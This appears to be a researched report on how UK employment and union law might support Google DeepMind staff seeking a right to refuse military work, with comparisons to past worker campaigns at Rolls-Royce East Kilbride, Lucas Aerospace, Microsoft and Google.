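Equality law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In the leading case, *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a manager believed that climate change imposed a moral duty on people to change how they lived. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify for protection if it was sincere, coherent and serious, concerned an important aspect of human life, was more than an opinion based on present information, and was worthy of respect in a democratic society.

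The engineer's stated belief, that no one should be complicit in war crimes, is unlikely to fail the test for being unworthy of respect. Google might instead argue that it had no objection to this belief, which almost everybody shares, and that the engineer was really expressing an opinion about Gaza. A belief that building weapons is always wrong might fit the test more easily, since it doesn't depend on what is happening in one war.

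An employer can sometimes act against an employee over how they express a protected belief. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of a school employee who had lost her job over Facebook posts about relationships and gender. The school could lawfully dismiss her only if that was a proportionate response to something objectionable in how she had expressed her views, and the court found that it wasn't. On that approach, the tribunal may have to examine what the DeepMind flyers said and where the engineer put them. Dismissal would be easier to justify for harassing colleagues than for leaving leaflets in a kitchen.

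Refusing to do a task is harder to defend legally than voicing an objection to it. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in Islington, refused for religious reasons to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2009 and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the result in 2013, although colleagues could have covered for her. Her employer's aim of treating the public equally weighed heavily in its favour. Google couldn't claim quite the same justification for requiring a particular engineer to work on a military project, but it might still persuade a tribunal that it needed to control how it assigned staff.

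The best-known British right of conscientious objection outside the armed forces, in the Abortion Act 1967, is narrower than many DeepMind staff would want. It lets people refuse to take part in abortions, but in a 2014 case brought by two Glasgow midwives, the Supreme Court limited it to hands-on involvement in the treatment and excluded supervising or delegating to other staff. By analogy, a clause that let engineers refuse to "participate" in military work might cover the person who adapts Gemini for an army but not the people who improved the underlying model. The unions would need to define how close to the military use an employee's work must be for the employee to refuse it.

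A contractual right would spare employees most of this litigation. They would only have to prove that a project fell within the clause, not that a belief was philosophical or that Google had broken the law. Researchers with rare skills could ask for such a clause individually, with or without a union. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Method Decision* confirms that an imposed bargaining procedure doesn't stop workers from negotiating their own terms. Asking individually would help the few people Google most wants to keep, but a software engineer who is easy to replace would have little chance of getting the clause.

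### What recognition could bring without a right to bargain over AI

Recognition would give the unions a right under section 181 to information that their representatives need for bargaining, provided that disclosing it is good industrial relations practice. If Google refused, they could complain to the CAC, which could order disclosure and, if Google still refused, impose terms of employment. But the right would cover only the subjects for which Google recognises the unions. They could use it to ask how the company sets bonuses, including whether people who decline projects receive less.

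The unions almost certainly couldn't use it to obtain the classified Pentagon agreement. The law exempts information that was given to the employer in confidence, or whose release would seriously damage the business or harm national security. A minister can settle the national security question with a certificate that the CAC has to accept. Staff who hope recognition will let them see military contracts before Google signs them would need Google to agree to this separately.

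Recognition would also limit Google's direct dealings with union members. Section 145B penalises certain offers that would take members' terms out of collective bargaining, as Lord Leggatt explained in the 2021 Supreme Court case *Kostal v Dunkley*. If pay talks became difficult, for example, Google couldn't offer union members a bonus for accepting its terms without the union. It could still hold staff meetings about its military work and argue that its contracts were sound.

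The unions' most useful gain might be the ability to trade one subject for another. When Wills introduced the short list, he gave the example of a union that wanted to bargain over pensions, which were not on it. The employer might agree in return for a concession on time off for union duties. At DeepMind, the unions could accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for a right of moral refusal. Google would have no duty to accept the trade, but it spends heavily to keep its researchers, and a clause about a small number of military projects might be cheaper than higher salaries for 1,200 people.

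Members would have to want an ethical clause enough to give up money for it. Those who joined for better pay might object, and the union could lose them if it kept sacrificing their pay rises for the clause.

Pay talks could also lead to a lawful strike without an argument about whether military contracts are a proper subject for bargaining. If Google rejected a pay claim, the unions could ballot their members on a strike, which would cost the company as much as one over Gaza. Google might then offer a moral refusal clause as part of the settlement. The pay claim would have to be genuine, because a court could treat the strike as political and stop it if the unions' internal messages showed that members would accept any pay offer once Google dropped its Pentagon work.

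## Have workers elsewhere won limits on military or surveillance work?

Workers have sometimes stopped particular military work, but they have rarely won a lasting rule about whom their employer may supply. In the 1970s, Scottish engineers kept four Chilean jet engines out of service for four years. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 after staff protests, though journalists' reporting probably influenced that decision more. Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, the Alphabet Workers Union and the Google employees who staged sit-ins in 2024 won no limits on military work.

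| Case | Demand | Recognised union | Pressure | Concession | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce, East Kilbride, 1974–78 | No work on Chilean air force engines | Yes | The whole workforce refused one job | None formally, but the engines stayed in their crates | Four years |
| Lucas Aerospace, from 1976 | Make civilian products instead of arms | Yes, but not the committee behind the plan | A detailed plan and lobbying | None on products | Nothing to last |
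| Microsoft, 2024–25 | End cloud contracts with Israel | No, a campaign group | Petition, protests and press reports | Ended some services to one unit | The unit had already moved its data |
| Alphabet Workers Union, since 2021 | Keep Google out of "the business of war" | Only for some contractors | Public statements | None on military work | Nothing to last |
| Google sit-ins, 2024 | Cancel Project Nimbus and address harassment | No | Occupying offices | None, and about 50 people lost their jobs | Nothing to last |

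### The Chilean engines at East Kilbride

Chile's air force used Hawker Hunter jets in the coup that brought General Pinochet to power in September 1973. By then, a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, was the only one in the world that serviced their engines, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018). At a union meeting a few days after the coup, Robert Somerville, a shop steward at the plant, proposed a motion condemning the new regime, and the meeting passed it.

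In April 1974, the plant's works committee recommended that nobody touch the Chilean engines that came in for maintenance, and the workforce agreed. John Keenan, one of the stewards, recalls in Unite Live's *How solidarity saved lives* that the plant had nine unions but "we spoke as one voice". Tribune (2024) reports that 3,000 engineering union members took part.

They refused a single job, so they presumably gave up much less than they would have in a strike. Management couldn't reassign the work because everyone had refused it and there was no other plant to send it to. A right of moral refusal would look like this if everybody used it at once.

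The engines rusted in the factory grounds until somebody took them away one night in 1978. By then a Scottish court had issued a writ to establish who owned them, and the government had granted an export licence on 20 July, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 28 July 1978 vol 395 cc1061-4* (1978). A minister told the House of Lords that the licence had taken eight or nine months. The government therefore caused part of the delay, but the engines would probably have left years earlier without the boycott.

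It is less clear how much the boycott hurt Pinochet. Bustos Sierra (2015) makes a very large claim in the title of *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years*. He later directed a documentary about the workers, so he has a stake in the story. A Hawker Hunter has one engine, so four engines directly account for only four aircraft. The boycott may have grounded more if Chile had nowhere else to send its other engines, but showing this would require records of which jets flew. The workers never knew what effect they had, according to STUC, the Scottish trade union federation. In 2015, Chile's government recognised the boycott by giving three of them its highest honour for foreign civilians.

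Accounts of how it ended also differ. Workers' Liberty, an activist site, writes that the employer, the Labour government and union officials eventually forced the workers to give up, and that the workers then left the bolts loose. But Keenan recalls that nobody did any work on the engines, and the Herald also describes a refusal that lasted until the engines disappeared.

Rolls-Royce does not appear to have promised anything about future customers. The workers controlled what happened to the four engines only while they were in the factory.

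### The Lucas plan

Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, which made aircraft systems, wanted to change what the whole company produced. About half of its output went to the defence sector, and it had cut some 5,000 jobs between 1970 and 1975. Stewards from its sites around the country formed an unofficial committee, the combine, and collected ideas from the workforce. International Socialism, a left-wing journal, reported that the combine represented all 13,000 of the company's manual and office workers.

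In January 1976 the combine published about 200 pages describing 150 products that Lucas could make instead of arms. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) lists dialysis machines, heat pumps, a vehicle for children with spina bifida and a bus that could also run on railways. The stewards wanted to save jobs as well as reduce arms production, and considered cuts in defence spending "inevitable and desirable".

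Management rejected the plan three months later, arguing that military aircraft were socially useful too because the country needed them for its defence. It refused to deal with the combine and told the stewards to go through the official unions.

The stewards turned to the Labour government. Tony Benn, the industry secretary, had encouraged them in 1974, but his successors referred them back to the unions as well. The unions' umbrella body, the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, replied in 1978 that its constitution had no provision for recognising combines. It did meet Lucas's management that year, but to discuss employment. When Lucas announced a plant near Liverpool with about 500 skilled jobs, the Confederation claimed some of the credit.

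McLoughlin considers the unions the main obstacle to the plan. This is a warning for DeepMind's staff, who are campaigning for the union recognition that the Lucas workers already had. The Lucas unions could meet management, but the officials who attended cared more about jobs than about what the company made.

The plan also had weaknesses. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, thought a large move from military to civilian production would take about five years and heavy investment, and might eliminate jobs at companies already making similar products. A reviewer in the left-wing magazine *Marxism Today* objected that a product could be feasible and useful without being profitable. While the East Kilbride workers had asked Rolls-Royce to do without one piece of work, the combine was asking Lucas to stake much of its business on new markets. It also relied on persuasion, so management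 could refuse without immediate consequences.

DeepMind's organisers are better placed in one respect, because the CWU and Unite have officially made the recognition claim with them. But the unions' other members may have different interests. In 2016 workers in Unite published a pamphlet proposing to move jobs from arms production into renewable energy, so the Lucas argument still has support within Unite.

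### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 15 May 2024, Microsoft employees and an outside organisation launched No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign named after the company's cloud service, Azure. In a petition, they demanded that Microsoft end its Azure contracts with the Israeli government and protect staff who spoke up for Palestinians.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited such use.

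Employees stepped up their protests that summer. Some set up encampments at Microsoft's headquarters, and others got into the office of its president, Brad Smith, and streamed video from inside. The company fired four people over these actions, according to techyes' *Microsoft fires two more protesters no azure for apartheid*. On 25 September it partly gave way on the contracts. Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

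This was much less than the campaign had asked for. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International notes that it still supplied the ministry with other products, some for military use. The decision also came late. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit seems to have moved its surveillance data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of The Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

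The journalists deserve most of the credit. The staff campaign had run for well over a year without getting any services cut off, but Microsoft acted about seven weeks after The Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its customer privacy promises. The company also had a commercial motive, since Smith told employees that customers' trust in its handling of data had "business value".

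The protests probably still helped. Smith began his message by acknowledging that many employees cared about the subject, and Microsoft might have taken longer or done less if they had stayed quiet. He also wrote that The Guardian's reports relied "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, so other sources may have been employees. If so, some staff may have achieved more by talking to reporters than their colleagues did by occupying the president's office.

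Microsoft's terms also prohibited mass surveillance, so the journalists could check whether its services were being used in breach of them. The company found evidence in its own business records that supported parts of the story, and it was able to switch the services off. If any of these conditions had been missing, the article might have produced only bad publicity.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

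Google employees in the United States have had a union since January 2021, but it can't make the company negotiate. The Alphabet Workers Union began with about 225 dues-paying members, according to Butler Eagle's *Some Google workers form labor union*. It is open to contractors as well as Google's own staff and belongs to the Communications Workers of America, which is separate from Britain's CWU. Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions* calls it a "minority union", meaning that it organises workers who choose to join but hasn't won majority support or the right to bargain for everyone.

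The union has won bargaining rights for some small groups of contractors. In 2022, Google Fiber shop workers in Kansas City, who were formally employed by a contracting firm, voted 9 to 1 to unionise and became the union's first members with those rights, Fortune (2022) reported. Another group, employed through the consultancy Accenture, secured a contract in December 2024.

Google refused to bargain with the Accenture group, saying it did not employ them. The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google’s obligation to bargain* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces private-sector labour law, found this refusal illegal. By then the workers had spent more than a year under a contract that Google, their other employer, had not helped negotiate. They wanted a say in benefits and working conditions, and the ruling did not concern how Google's technology was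 used.

The Alphabet Workers Union has made public statements about military work. When Google began supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, the union quoted the 2018 pledge in its *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) and complained that workers had "no way of knowing" which military uses their work would serve. Four months later, Google extended its Pentagon work to classified networks.

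Job security seems to mobilise more of Google's staff than Pentagon work does. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders delivered the petition in July 2026. The letter against classified work had gathered around 1,000 signatures that spring. The layoffs petition may have had more time and better organisation behind it, so the gap doesn't measure how much staff care about each issue. But it suggests that a union at Google could recruit many more people over jobs than over Pentagon work.

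### The 2024 dismissals

The Google employees who took the most disruptive action against Project Nimbus lost their jobs and did not change the contract. On 16 April 2024 they protested at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) report that the sit-ins in New York and California lasted nearly ten hours. According to a court summary in Legal Newsline, protesters in Sunnyvale entered the empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, where they used a banner to demand that he drop Nimbus and put up signs with messages including "no AI for military".

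Police arrested at least nine people. Google fired at least 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, National Review reports. The company cited breaches of its code of conduct and other policies. No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the protest, put the total fired at roughly 50, but Google declined to confirm that figure.

One of those who lost their jobs, a New York employee named Skaf who had worked at Google since 2009, had first asked in 2021 whether Nimbus complied with the AI principles, which then still contained the weapons pledge. According to her legal complaint, quoted in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026), Google responded by informally flagging her. Google may dispute this, but if it is accurate, citing the pledge did little to help her even while it was in force.

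Dozens of the dismissed workers complained to the NLRB to get their jobs back, Associated Press' *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* (2024) reported. A later case at Microsoft suggests that this could be difficult. The company fired two organisers of a 2024 protest on its campus, and the board's lawyers advised in July 2026 that the firings were lawful, according to NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). US law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, but the lawyers found that the protest was about Israel and Gaza. They also rejected as too remote the argument that contracts with Israel could hurt Microsoft's finances and therefore employees' pay.

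The Google protesters have a somewhat better argument, because they explicitly demanded that the company deal with harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. But they could lose protection for occupying an executive's office, whatever their demands were. The Microsoft advice is not a ruling by the board, and a lawyer at McCarter & English thinks a board under another administration could decide differently.

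Some of the dismissed workers have done better under discrimination law. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let their retaliation claim against Google proceed but dismissed their state-law claims, according to Bloomberg's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025). She decided only that the claim needed more facts. Part of Skaf's separate lawsuit survived in July 2026. Even if they all win, the courts would compensate them for how Google treated them, and Nimbus would continue.

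### Research on technology workers' organising

Academic research offers some evidence on why technology workers organise, but little on which campaigns succeed. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces, most of them full-time employees of technology companies. The organisers described unstable, fragmented workplaces that made organising harder, which contradicts the industry's image of secure and privileged jobs. Their gains included organising experience and a sense of community.

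The researchers also review earlier work showing that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts whether technology workers later organise over labour issues. DeepMind fits this pattern, since workers there wrote letters about military contracts before they joined a union. Another study they cite found that engineers feel cut off from the eventual effects of their work because each builds only one part of a long supply chain. People who improve a general model like Gemini are in a similar position.

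Sum and colleagues recruited participants through organisers' networks and a conference, so they probably missed many people who had given up or had never wanted a union. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The team also left out some results because employers might use them against unions. That is understandable, but the missing results may include the weaknesses that other organisers most need to know about.

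The review also notes that retaliation, including dismissal, has become more common, and that foreign staff on employer-sponsored visas are especially vulnerable because they can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. Some of DeepMind's London staff presumably face the same risk under British visa rules.

### How DeepMind compares

Like the East Kilbride workers, DeepMind's staff have rare skills, and they could refuse some equally specific tasks. If the Pentagon wanted Gemini's safety settings changed and only one London team could do it, that team could hold up the work by refusing together. But Google also has engineers in California, and there may be few jobs that only London can do. Software is also harder to withhold than an engine. A jet eventually stops flying if nobody services it, but a copy of Gemini already on a classified network will keep working, though it will fall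 behind newer models.

They have less in common with the Microsoft case. Google no longer has a published rule against abusive surveillance that a journalist could show it had broken, and the leaked Nimbus contract reportedly bars it from suspending Israel's access. Reporters would also find it much harder to get evidence of misuse on the Pentagon's classified networks. Restoring the 2018 pledge would fix only the first of these problems. Stronger whistleblower protection might make evidence about Nimbus easier to get.

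The demand to end all use by two militaries looks more like the demands that failed. Like the Lucas combine and the Nimbus protesters, DeepMind's staff are asking their employer to give up a whole line of business. Google has another reason to refuse, because the US government has already punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. By contrast, in the 1970s the British government left the Chilean engines to the courts and took its time over the export licence.

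The staff are still in a stronger position than the people Google fired in 2024. They are using a legal recognition process, backed by two established unions, and British law gives some protection to a strike over their own duties. Winning the ballot would also give them more bargaining power than the Alphabet Workers Union, which still can't make Google negotiate for most of its members. But the Lucas workers had recognised unions and still failed, so the staff would also need negotiators who keep pressing on military work when Google offers something else.

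On this record, workers have a much better chance of stopping particular tasks than of ending all work for a customer. The 2018 Maven protest, which Fortune (2021) credits with forcing Google to let the contract lapse, fits this pattern. It concerned one project, and the contract had an end date, so Google could leave without breaking it. A recognised union could prepare for the next renewal of the Pentagon agreement months in advance.
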